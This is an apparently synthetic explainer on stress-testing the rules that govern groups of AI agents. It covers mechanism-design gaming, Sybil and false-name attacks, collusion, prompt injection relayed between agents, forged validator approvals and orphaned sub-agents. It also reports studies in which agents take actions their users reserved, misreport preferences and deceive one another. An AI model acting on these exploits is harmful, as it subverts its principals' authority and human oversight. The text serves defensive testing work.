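# Stress-testing the rules that govern groups of AI agents

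## What are the rules that govern a group of AI agents, and how can a rule be attacked?

The rules that govern a group of AI agents set out what the agents may or must do towards one another. A rule can settle who may hand work to whom, when a case has to go to a human, how many agents must agree before the group acts, or who gets a shared resource first. Organisations need such rules for agents for much the same reasons they need them for staff. Stress-testing the rules means trying to make them fail before the group goes into service, by adding faulty agents, attackers or more work than the group can handle. A faulty agent may be malicious, incompetent, misconfigured or switched off.

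### Agents, principals and groups

Each agent combines a large language model with software that lets the model act. The model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The software turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and feeds the results back. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls this software scaffolding. A draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) describes the same loop, in which an agent alternates between a language model and a set of tools until it reaches a stopping condition. Because nobody writes out the steps in advance, agents are flexible but hard to predict, and two runs on the same input may differ.

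An agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when the two want different things. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect the problem to change once agents act for many people and firms who don't know one another's objectives.

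Groups differ in who is in charge. Often an orchestrator, itself an agent, divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and assembles the results. Other groups work on a common problem with no agent in charge. Departments may also run standing agents. For example, a personnel agent enrols a new employee, an IT agent opens the accounts and a finance agent sets up the pay. Groups of agents can already work for days with little supervision. In August 2026 Anthropic set a team of its Claude agents to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked in parallel for eleven days, largely on their own, and checked one another's statements.

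Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls every agent in the group. When the agents belong to several organisations, it is much less clear who can set the rules, let alone test them.

### Messaging standards and governing rules

The technical standards that connect agents do not govern them. The best-known standard for linking one agent to another is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produced. A caller can see the other agent's card and the progress of the task, but not that agent's model, memory or plan. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools.

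A2A specifies how a request travels between agents, but mostly leaves open whether the sender should make it and whether the receiver should grant it. Under version 1.0, an agent can pause in the middle of a task to ask for authorisation. If it is working for another agent, that agent can pause too, and so on until the request reaches a person. But as AGNTCY points out in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the specification doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. An A2A request also has no field naming the operation it asks for, so the receiving agent has to infer the operation from free text. A company that requires approval for restarting a production server therefore has nothing definite to check its rule against when one agent sends a request to another, unless it adds a field of its own. AGNTCY develops an identity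 system meant to fill part of this gap, so it has an interest in the gap existing, but it quotes the specification's own wording.

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines five such protocols for governing rules. Its checklist, drawn partly from Elinor Ostrom's work on common resources and from the parliamentary manual *Robert's Rules of Order*, has six items: membership, deliberation, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to humans, and a tamper-evident log. None of the five protocols fully supports any item, and all of them lack voting, a record of dissent, and escalation to humans.

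The verdict on escalation is defensible even though A2A has a mechanism for pausing a task, because an escalation rule has to state when a case must be escalated, and A2A supplies only the means of doing so. Kang and Diponegoro also count IBM's Agent Communication Protocol separately, although according to Ghumare it merged into A2A in 2025. Neither point changes much. A standard can carry a ballot from one agent to another, but it does not check whether the voter was entitled to vote or whether enough votes came in. Whoever deploys the group has to add those checks, either in program code, which can block a forbidden action outright, or in the agents' written instructions, which work only as far as the agents follow them.

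### Four families of rule

**Delegation** rules determine who may hand a task to whom, and with what powers. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating work, unlike just dividing it up, also transfers authority and responsibility. A delegation rule usually assumes that the agent making a request has the authority it appears to have and asks for something its principal would want. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the zone of indifference, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without further thought. If that zone is wide, a small misreading at the top of a chain of agents can pass through every agent below.

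**Escalation** rules determine when an agent must pass a decision to a human or a higher authority instead of acting on it. The trigger may be a sum of money, low confidence or an irreversible action. The weak assumption is usually that reviewers have enough capacity, because one person can oversee only so many agents without tiring and missing things. Management scholars call the equivalent limit for human managers the span of control. Escalation rules also rely on the agent to recognise which cases to escalate and describe them truthfully.

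**Voting and consensus** rules turn several opinions into one decision. They often include a quorum, the number of participants or votes the group needs before it may decide. These rules assume that participants err independently. Suppose each of five agents wrongly approves one bad case in ten. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five will approve the same bad case less than 1% of the time. If they all err on the same cases, the figure is 10%, the same as for a single agent. Agents built on the same or similar models may well be closer to the second situation.

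Finally, **coordination** rules govern shared work and resources, such as who goes first, who may lock a file, and how much of a budget each agent may use. They tend to rely on the assumptions that there is enough for everyone, that agents take only what they need, and that events happen when expected. Kang and Diponegoro leave resource allocation off their list because they regard it as an outcome of governance. But the order of a queue determines what one agent can do to another, and an agent can exploit that order as easily as a vote.

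### The refund desk

Take a refund desk at an online shop. The desk is invented, and so are its figures. An intake agent reads incoming claims and acts as the orchestrator. Five assessor agents judge whether a claim is justified, a payment agent sends the money, and a human supervisor handles what the agents may not decide. The shop is the principal. This is the whole rule sheet:

| Subject | Rule | Family |
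|---|---|---|
| Handing over work | The intake agent may hand tasks to any agent. | Delegation |
| Claims up to $200 | The payment agent pays without a vote. | Voting (exemption) |
| Claims above $200 and up to $5,000 | The payment agent pays if at least three of the five assessors approve. | Voting |
| Larger or unclear claims | The claim goes to the supervisor, who can review 40 a day. | Escalation |
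| Payments | All agents share one payment queue. | Coordination |

In an ordinary case, a customer asks for a $900 refund on a broken bicycle. The intake agent sends the claim to the assessors, four of them approve it, and it joins the queue. The payment agent pays the customer when the claim's turn comes.

### The model, the message and the rule

An attacker can target a group of AI agents through its models, its messages or its rules. An attack on the model changes how an agent responds to what it reads, for instance through an instruction hidden in a document. An attack on the messages interferes with communication between agents without changing their models. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, list impersonating an agent and flooding it with traffic among these dangers, and they successfully attacked both MCP and A2A.

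Genuine members who send only true messages can still attack a rule. In a familiar tactic from human assemblies, members who expect to lose a vote stay away so that the meeting falls short of its quorum, and the motion fails even though everyone has followed the rule as written. A rule's exploitability is how much a participant can gain by such departures from the intended behaviour. Mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for self-interested players, tries to measure and reduce it.

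The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Better training may make a model harder to fool. A cryptographic signature proves who sent a message, but not that the sender should have had the power to send it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent system into seven layers, with governance and coordination between agents each in a separate layer from the underlying model, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Real attackers will combine targets, for example by using a fooled model to cast a vote that a weak rule allows to count. Chu also observes that a combination of individually authorised actions can cause harm. A filter that inspects actions one at a time is likely to miss such harm.

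### How a rule fails when everyone obeys it

A rule can fail without an attacker. The standard example is a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. Programmers call this deadlock.

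*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the five seats to copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each step a copy could pick up a fork, put its forks down or wait, and all five moved at once. The group deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs. The experimenters then added a rule that philosophers in even-numbered seats reach for the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats reach for the left. Under this rule, some neighbours compete for the same first fork, and the loser holds nothing, which leaves the fork on its other side free for someone else. The group never deadlocked in 20 runs with the rule. Three rounds of discussion before each move worked equally well, but with a single round the group still deadlocked in 87% of runs.

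Under the original rules, five different models deadlocked at rates from 25% to 90%, so the model made some difference. Hasan and BusiReddyGari therefore go too far in concluding that the protocol decides the outcome and the model's capability does not. Their comparison of protocols also rests on the model that did worst, and twenty runs without a deadlock are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%. The benchmark records a deadlock as soon as every agent is stuck, although the agents could still have put their forks down. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be able to escape on their own. The experiment still shows that a group can deadlock when every agent makes only legal moves and none is hostile. Part of the reason is that identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same choice, whereas players choosing their moves at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs.

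### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide what they want from a system of this kind into safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing forbidden happens. At the refund desk, one safety property is that the payment agent never pays a claim above $200 without approval from three assessors or the supervisor. Liveness means that the required thing eventually happens: every claim that arrives gets a decision. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the two look like this, where G stands for "at every moment" and F for "now or at some later moment":

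- Safety: G (paid above $200 → approved)
- Liveness: G (claim arrived → F decided)

Testers can prove a breach of safety from a log because it happens at a definite moment, but no finite log is enough to prove a breach of liveness, since the group might still reach a decision after the log ends. Testers therefore set a deadline and check whether the group meets it. Hasan and BusiReddyGari, for example, counted a run as a deadlock if it had not served the required meals within 30 steps.

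A desk that never pays anyone satisfies the safety property. Likewise, under the scoring in another version of the puzzle, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), a group in which nobody eats can still score 1.0 points if it avoids deadlock and the penalty for idling. Lists of requirements for agents now usually cover both safety and liveness. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), for example, sets out 30 properties in temporal logic, including these two and fairness. With language models, safety becomes "a matter of probability", as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) puts it. An agent may act differently on each run, so one clean run proves little, and the tester has to find out how often a property fails.

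### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

A test of a single agent measures how it responds to inputs the tester has chosen. In a group, most of its inputs come from other agents, including their mistakes, and the tester may never have thought of them. Some of the properties that matter also belong to the group rather than to any single agent. Examining one assessor, however thoroughly, cannot show whether five assessors err independently, and testing the intake agent on one claim cannot show how many claims reach the supervisor on a busy Monday. Reid and colleagues summarize the point as "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The puzzle of the forks shows that a group can fail even when each member passes alone, since any philosopher seated alone at the table will pick up two forks and eat. Experiments on live groups are needed to find out how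 often this happens in practice.

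## What does mechanism design say about which rules can be gamed?

A tester can use the mathematics of mechanism design to find some of a rule's weaknesses before any agent runs under it. Game theorists take a game's rules as given and ask how players who pursue their own ends will behave. Mechanism designers start from the result they want and look for rules that will lead such players to produce it. They developed the theory for voters, taxpayers and bidders, but it also applies to software agents to the extent that those agents have consistent aims.

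### When honesty is the best strategy

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined a game form as a list of what each player may do and which outcome follows from every combination of moves. A game form becomes a game when we add utilities, the numbers that express how much each player values each outcome. The refund desk's rule sheet is close to a game form. If three assessors approve a $900 claim, the shop pays, whatever the assessors wanted.

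A strategy is dominant if it serves a player's goals at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term incentive compatibility in 1972 for rules under which the intended behaviour is also in each participant's interest. In the strongest form of incentive compatibility, which economists call strategy-proofness, telling the truth is a dominant strategy. A weaker form requires only that telling the truth serves each participant at least as well as lying, on average, when everyone else is honest.

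The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $90 to an agent. Its bid affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays. If it bids less than $90, it may lose an item it could have bought for less than $90, and if it bids more, it may win at a price above $90. Bidding $90 is therefore a dominant strategy.

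According to the revelation principle, if every player has a dominant strategy in some elaborate procedure, such as one with several rounds or coded signals, then a rule that asks players for their preferences directly can produce the same outcome. The direct rule plays the elaborate procedure on each player's behalf, using the strategy that is dominant for the preferences the player reported. Honesty is dominant under this rule, because a player who lies only gets the wrong strategy played for it. Gibbard's paper already contains this idea, and Roger Myerson extended it in 1979 to players who are unsure of one another's preferences. Anyone who wants to show that no procedure can do a job therefore has to check only the rules that ask for preferences directly.

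### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard used game forms to prove a theorem about voting, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. The theorem covers rules that pick exactly one winner, without using chance, from the ballots of a finite group of voters, each of whom may hold any strict ranking of the options. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win.

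Suppose the refund desk lets its five assessors choose between a refund, a replacement and a refusal. They use the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. Ties go to the refund. Three assessors rank refund first, replacement second and refusal last. The other two rank replacement first, refusal second and refund last. Replacement wins by 7 points to 6. If one of the three moves replacement from second place to last, refund and replacement tie at 6 points, and the customer gets a refund.

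| Option | All honest | One false ballot | Two false ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Replacement | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Refusal | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The false ballot is valid, and nothing in the log distinguishes it from a sincere one. The two assessors on the other side can't retaliate, since they already rank replacement first and refund last. This matters even if an assessor has no wishes of its own, because if an attacker has taken it over, the relevant ranking is the attacker's.

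A rule can avoid the theorem's conclusion by failing one of its conditions. When only two options can win, a majority vote is strategy-proof, so no single assessor gains by voting against its own view in the desk's ordinary vote to approve or reject. But splitting a three-way choice into two successive yes-or-no votes doesn't avoid the theorem, because the whole procedure still has three possible outcomes. Gibbard's more general result covers any game form, including one with rounds of debate before the vote.

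Limiting what voters can want is another way to prevent gaming. Suppose each assessor has a preferred refund and wants the result to be as close to it as possible. Each names a sum, and the desk pays the median. If the median is $400, an assessor that wants $500 can't raise the refund by naming $5,000 instead, as it could if the desk paid the average.

Randomness can also help prevent gaming. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studies rules in which ballots set the probability of each option. One simple strategy-proof rule draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Nobody can gain by lying, but one hostile assessor among five would decide a fifth of all cases on average.

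### One participant under several names

These results assume that the number of participants is known. Online, one attacker can pose as many participants, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that in peer-to-peer networks such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. At the refund desk, a customer whose $900 claim would fail the assessors' vote could send five claims of $180 from five accounts, and the payment agent would pay each one without a vote.

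A strategy-proof mechanism can still be gamed by bidders who use false names. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), which is strategy-proof, extends the second-price auction to several items. It picks the allocation with the highest total of bids and charges each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders by taking part. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, proved that a bidder can gain under VCG by entering under several names.

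For example, suppose a company auctions two hours on a shared server. Agent X needs both hours for a job worth $100, and agent Y needs both for a job worth $80. If both bid honestly, X wins and pays $80. But if Y enters under two names, each bidding $100 for one hour, its combined $200 beats X's $100. The fee for each name is what the hours would be worth to the other bidders without it, going by their bids, minus what they are worth to those bidders with it. Both amounts are $100, so Y gets both hours for free.

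A rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by using extra identities. Yokoo and colleagues also proved that no auction of this kind can both be false-name-proof and always give the items to those who value them most. Selling the two hours only as a bundle would stop Y's trick, but it would waste an hour whenever two agents needed one each. An earlier paper, *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000), offers a compromise that resists false names. It did better in simulations than always selling everything in one bundle, but it cannot guarantee the best allocation.

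### Why resistance to one liar is not enough

Even when every identity is genuine, a strategy-proof rule guarantees only that nobody gains by lying alone. In a second-price auction with bidders who value the item at $90, $65 and $40, the first wins and pays $65. If the second bidder agrees to stay out, the first pays only $40, and the two can share the $25 saved. Voters can also gain by lying together. If ties in the refund vote went to replacement, one false ballot would achieve nothing, but two would still make the refund win by 6 points to 5. Language-model agents can form such coalitions. In the simulated market of *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to one another.

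An early software design shows how much a rule may depend on the system around it. *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) applied mechanism design to programs that arrange meetings. Each user spreads "convenience points" over the available times, and the system picks the time with the highest total. This alone would reward users for exaggerating their preferences, so the full version adds a tax in points, on the same principle as VCG. Suppose the evening beats the morning by 11 points to 7, and 5 of the 11 come from one user. Without that user, the morning would have won by 7 to 6, so the system taxes that user 1 point.

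Ephrati and colleagues limited their claim to closed systems, such as a single company. In such a system, the operator controls how many points each user gets, members have to attend the meetings, and the system can check that nobody trades points on the side. They warn that such trading "would undermine our mechanism". A group of agents from several firms may meet none of these conditions.

Their simplest version, which books each meeting as the request arrives, also shows that a rule can be hard to game and still produce bad results. In one of their examples, the first meeting takes a slot where it scores a total of 11 points. The second meeting would have scored 44 in that slot, but is forced into one worth nothing to anyone.

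### Exploitability and harm

A yes-or-no verdict on whether a rule can be gamed is of limited use, since by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the answer is so often yes. The size of the possible gain is more informative. For a rule and a coalition of at most *k* participants:

- Exploitability E(*k*) = the largest value of (the coalition's total payoff when it departs from the intended behaviour − its total payoff when it complies), over all such coalitions, all preferences the participants may have, and all available departures, while everyone outside the coalition complies.
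- Harm = (everyone else's total payoff when the coalition complies − their total payoff when it departs).

A strategy-proof rule has E(1) = 0. In the auction above, the best possible gain is zero for one bidder, $25 for two and $65 for all three, who can agree not to bid against one another and pay nothing. Adding up payoffs makes sense if the members can compensate one another. If they can't, a tester should count only departures from which every member gains. Where a group can't verify identities, *k* has to count names instead of people, so an attacker can choose *k* by creating more names.

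Harm has to be measured separately because the size of the gain doesn't determine it. When the two highest bidders collude, they gain $25 and the seller loses $25. When agent Y wins the server under two names, Y gains $80, but X loses the $20 it would have made and the company loses $80 in fees, a total loss of $100. A participant can also do harm without gaining anything. The bidder who values the item at $65 can bid $89, still lose, and make the winner pay $24 more. The auction's E(1) is still zero, so a tester who expects sabotage as well as greed can't rely on exploitability alone.

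In the Borda example, the natural unit for measuring gains and losses is a place in an assessor's ranking. The dishonest assessor gets its first choice instead of its second, so it gains one place. Its two honest allies also gain one place each, but the two opponents get their last choice instead of their first and lose two places each, so the other four assessors lose a net two places. With three options, a lone liar can never gain more than one place under Borda, because its honest ballot already puts the largest possible gap in points between its first choice and its last.

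### Do language-model agents behave as the theory assumes?

Strategy-proofness is a property of the rule, so it holds however the agents work internally. Even an erratic agent can't do better for its principal by misreporting than by telling the truth. But only experiments can show whether the agent will tell the truth.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions with three bidders whose values lay between $0 and $49. They deliberately chose four older models that still made mistakes. All four underbid, by $0.50 to $5.30 on average. Many of their written plans proposed bidding a little under value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bid but not when they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, where the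 best strategy is to bid above value. It appears to have planned low bids out of habit instead of following the incentives.

Stronger models make much smaller errors. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts in the auctions where bidders knew their own values.

The way a rule is presented can change a weaker agent's behavior a lot, even when the incentives stay the same. In an ascending auction, the price rises step by step and each agent decides only whether to stay in. This format and the sealed bid are interchangeable under the revelation principle, yet the average underbid fell to between $0.10 and $1.20 when Zhu and colleagues switched from sealed bids to an ascending auction. One likely reason is that the safe choice is easier to see. While the price is below an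 agent's value, staying in for one more step can't turn out worse than leaving. Economists call a rule with this property obviously strategy-proof.

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bid and added a short explanation that the bid decides whether an agent wins, not what it pays. This cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, although the evidence weakens once they correct for having tried twenty variants. Telling agents to be risk-averse raised the error to $4.71. The agents followed this persona at their own expense, since risk aversion is no reason to bid below value in this auction. The agents' written plans were also a poor guide to their behaviour, since none of the 600 plans written after the helpful explanation repeated its point.

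Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on rules that assign five applicants to five places. In deferred acceptance, a school holds its best applicant so far and releases that applicant only if a better one arrives, so applicants can safely list their true first choice. The models reported honestly in 95% of cases, against about 55% for people in a comparable experiment. Under the Boston rule, acceptances are final at once, so an applicant rejected by its first choice may find its second already full. The agents often misreported under this rule, and many who did got a better place than they would have by being honest. Hoshino and colleagues had told every agent the others' preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible, but the result still suggests that a capable model will find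 a weakness in a rule without an attacker prompting it.

The same models also lied when lying could not help. Under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule, Gemini was mostly honest in only 70% to 90% of cases. Agents were less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described school admissions, although the two problems were formally identical. Some agents named the mechanisms and their dominant strategies in their reasoning, although the prompts had left these out. They may have been recalling textbook advice, which won't cover rules an organisation has written for itself.

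Agents may also cooperate or deceive when their incentives favour the opposite. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of small Llama models divide two goods. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods, so the best deal gave each its favourite. Splitting both goods evenly yields only 75% of the possible value, and pairs that reached a deal in free conversation averaged 75% to 76%. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may lead them to concede too early. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering game deceived one another in about 29% of messages when their goals were fully aligned, compared with 22% when they were competing. A designer who sees no conflict of interest might not think to test for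 deception.

Checking outcomes alone can miss these departures. In a second-price auction that Albayaydh and Zhao ran with values of $90, $65 and $40, the agent with the $90 value won every time with both Llama models. It bid its true value in all 30 runs with one model, but in only one run with the other. This did no harm because against honest rivals any bid above $65 wins at the same price. But the agent's lowest bid with the second model, $75, would have lost to an honest rival with a value of $85. A company that swaps one model for another therefore needs to measure behaviour again, even if the rule and its results look unchanged.

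A stress test of a voting rule can vary the order of the options on the ballot, which *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) found changed how GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 600 five-voter elections under five rules, including Borda. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120 per election, to determine whether a profitable lie exists and how large the gain can be. The benchmark records the change in everyone's welfare separately from the liar's gain. It also distinguishes agents that find a profitable lie from those that try one and fail, and from those that lie when there is nothing to gain. When a profitable lie exists, a randomly chosen ballot is one 22% of the time, so a model must beat that rate to be called strategic.

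Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published the benchmark without results for any language model. They designed half of its elections to allow a profitable lie, so even a full set of results would show only how well models exploit such a chance when it exists. To learn how often a profitable lie is possible at a particular refund desk, a tester would have to run the same exhaustive search on rankings from that desk's own cases.

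## How do delegation rules fail under attack?

Unlike the manipulators in the last section, who used powers of their own, such as a ballot, a bid or a second account, someone attacking a delegation rule uses another party's powers. An agent that delegates a task also passes on authority, so an attacker who can influence what one agent asks of another may be able to direct how that authority is used without having it themselves.

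### What a handover passes on

When one agent delegates to another, it can pass on the task, the data the task needs, the credentials (digital keys or tokens) that let the receiver act, and the purpose, including any limits the principal set. The sending agent usually writes the task and its limits afresh in free text at each step, while the receiving agent often already has its own credentials. A limit can therefore drop out of the text while the credentials stay as broad as before. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final action may then carry a valid identity but have lost its connection to what the user authorised.

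Delegation rules can fail even without an attacker. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some work and reserved other actions for later approval. For example, a user might ask the agents to prepare a batch of supplier payments but not issue them, while the agents had tools for both. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and agents working as equals did so in 0.7%. Groups under a supervisor agent did so in 11.7%, with the rate rising from 2.7% with one layer of supervision to 19.8% with three. The supervised groups also finished more of the work, 97% against 86%, so a company that compared only completion rates would pick the riskier design.

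More than seven in ten lost limits disappeared at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the request. Deeper groups didn't lose limits more often, but they more often went on to do what a lost limit had forbidden. Depth may not be the only reason, since these groups also made more handovers and tool calls.

Groups with a strong lead and weak workers did worst, which tests of either model alone would not have revealed. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role under a supervisor, the limit went missing in nearly half of the tasks, but the agents took reserved actions in only 1.0%. With the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano as the workers, the rate of reserved actions was 24.9%, compared with about 9% for all-Nano groups.

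### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) described the classic failure of delegated authority. A company that sold computer time had a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the company let it write to any file in its home directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it wiped out the billing records.

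The compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to specify which one it was using. An agent becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to use that authority for them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging notes has to supply a capability for the file, so they can't direct the compiler to a file they have no capability for.

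Surapani and colleagues name three ways in which language-model agents differ from Hardy's compiler. An agent's choices depend on its prompt and can vary from run to run, whereas the compiler followed fixed code. The compiler had two sources of authority, but an agent may get its authority from a user, an employer, an orchestrator and several outside services. Finally, Hardy's user made an explicit request, whereas an attacker can hide one in an email or document that the agent has to read, which is called prompt injection. The agent that reads the request may not be the one that acts on it. In a Microsoft exercise, an agent unwittingly relayed an attacker's request to another agent.

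### The failure at the refund desk

Suppose the supervisor asks the intake agent to read the day's unclear claims and summarise them, and allows nothing else. In one claim, for $180, the customer has written that the shop has already agreed to pay. The intake agent passes the claim to the payment agent as a refund that is due, without mentioning that it was only allowed to read and summarise. The payment agent, which has valid credentials for the shop's account, pays the refund.

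| Step | Check | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The claim arrives | Is the sender a customer? | The account is genuine. |
| The intake agent opens the claim | May it read claims? | The supervisor asked it to. |
| The intake agent hands over the refund | May it give work to the payment agent? | The rule sheet lets it hand tasks to any agent. |
| The payment agent looks at the amount | Does the claim need a vote? | Claims up to $200 do not. |
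| The bank receives the order | Are the credentials valid? | They belong to the payment agent. |

None of the five checks compares the payment with what the supervisor allowed. The limit disappeared at the third step, where the rule sheet covers only who may receive work, not what the sender may request. Signed messages would not have helped, because the intake agent did send the request. Surapani and colleagues describe a very similar case involving an inbox of invoices, where a finance agent makes a payment although the user had asked only for a summary.

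### Approvals from other agents

The payment agent trusted a request because of who sent it, and agents can trust approvals for the same reason. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a group of four agents in which a validator reviews each action before an executor carries it out on a database of emails. When they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and added no further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action. This shows that the executor provided no protection of its own, but not how easily an attacker could take over a validator, since the researchers built this one to fail.

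A defended version required a signed token for each task and separately checked each action against a written policy. It let no unsafe action through. When the attacker had the signing key, requiring a token alone worked no better than having no defence, but the policy check alone still blocked every unsafe action.

Forged approvals can do damage even when they don't get unsafe tasks approved. In a second attack, Safin and colleagues put a forged approval into a document that the agents retrieved. The validator, a Gemma 4 model, approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also rejected about half of the legitimate ones, apparently because the forgery made it stricter with all tasks. An attacker who only wants to delay the work would succeed this way. Adding an agent that removed such claims before the review cut the wrongful rejections from 49% to 7%.

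### Permissions that end before the work does

A genuine approval can also be out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests agents that lose permission mid-task. A tool for looking up current permissions cut a GPT model's unauthorised completions from 25 to 2, and the model used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Another test silently withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. Agents still published in 12 of 20 runs when the system checked only the state of the resource, and in none when it also checked their authority at publication.

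Shutting down an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has set to work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes orphaned sub-agents, which keep running unseen after someone terminates their supervisor, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that, in widely used agent frameworks, an action can still take effect after the operator has cancelled the run. At the refund desk, shutting down the intake agent would not cancel the refunds already waiting in the payment queue.

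Delegation rules need to limit who can stop an agent. According to *When Child Inherits* (2026), some frameworks don't check who may terminate whom, so an attacker can instruct one sub-agent to end another's task.

### The gap analysis in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker fully controls what an agent's model produces, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

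- a confused deputy;
- a stolen credential that the attacker uses from elsewhere;
- injected text that leads an agent to acquire or use permissions its task doesn't need;
- a compromised sub-agent with broader authority than its task requires.

From these they derive eight requirements and compare them with the default behaviour of popular software. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks, meet none. The Model Context Protocol does somewhat better:

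| Requirement | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a human's grant | Partial |
| Authority can only shrink at each handover | Absent |
| A credential works only for the agent that received it | Partial |
| Credentials expire quickly | Present |
| Keys change automatically | Partial |
| A revocation promptly reaches every point of control | Partial |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | Absent |
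| Software outside the model decides what to allow | Partial |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran the attacks only on LangGraph and inspected the code or specification of the other frameworks. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so these are gaps for developers to fill, not bugs. None of the nine existing standards they examined fills those gaps on its own.

They also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and issues a new, narrower token at each handover. It blocked all four threats and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad credential. This difference is largely due to the set-up, because the baseline passes on full access by design. The simulation did not use a language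 model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The broker also cannot stop a confused deputy from misusing the permissions its narrower token still grants.

### When the keeper of the permissions is compromised

The broker protects a group only if the broker is honest. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) drop that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They attack SAGA, a governance system in which a provider keeps a register of users and agents and decides which agents may contact each other. A Byzantine provider may behave in any way, including telling different agents different things.

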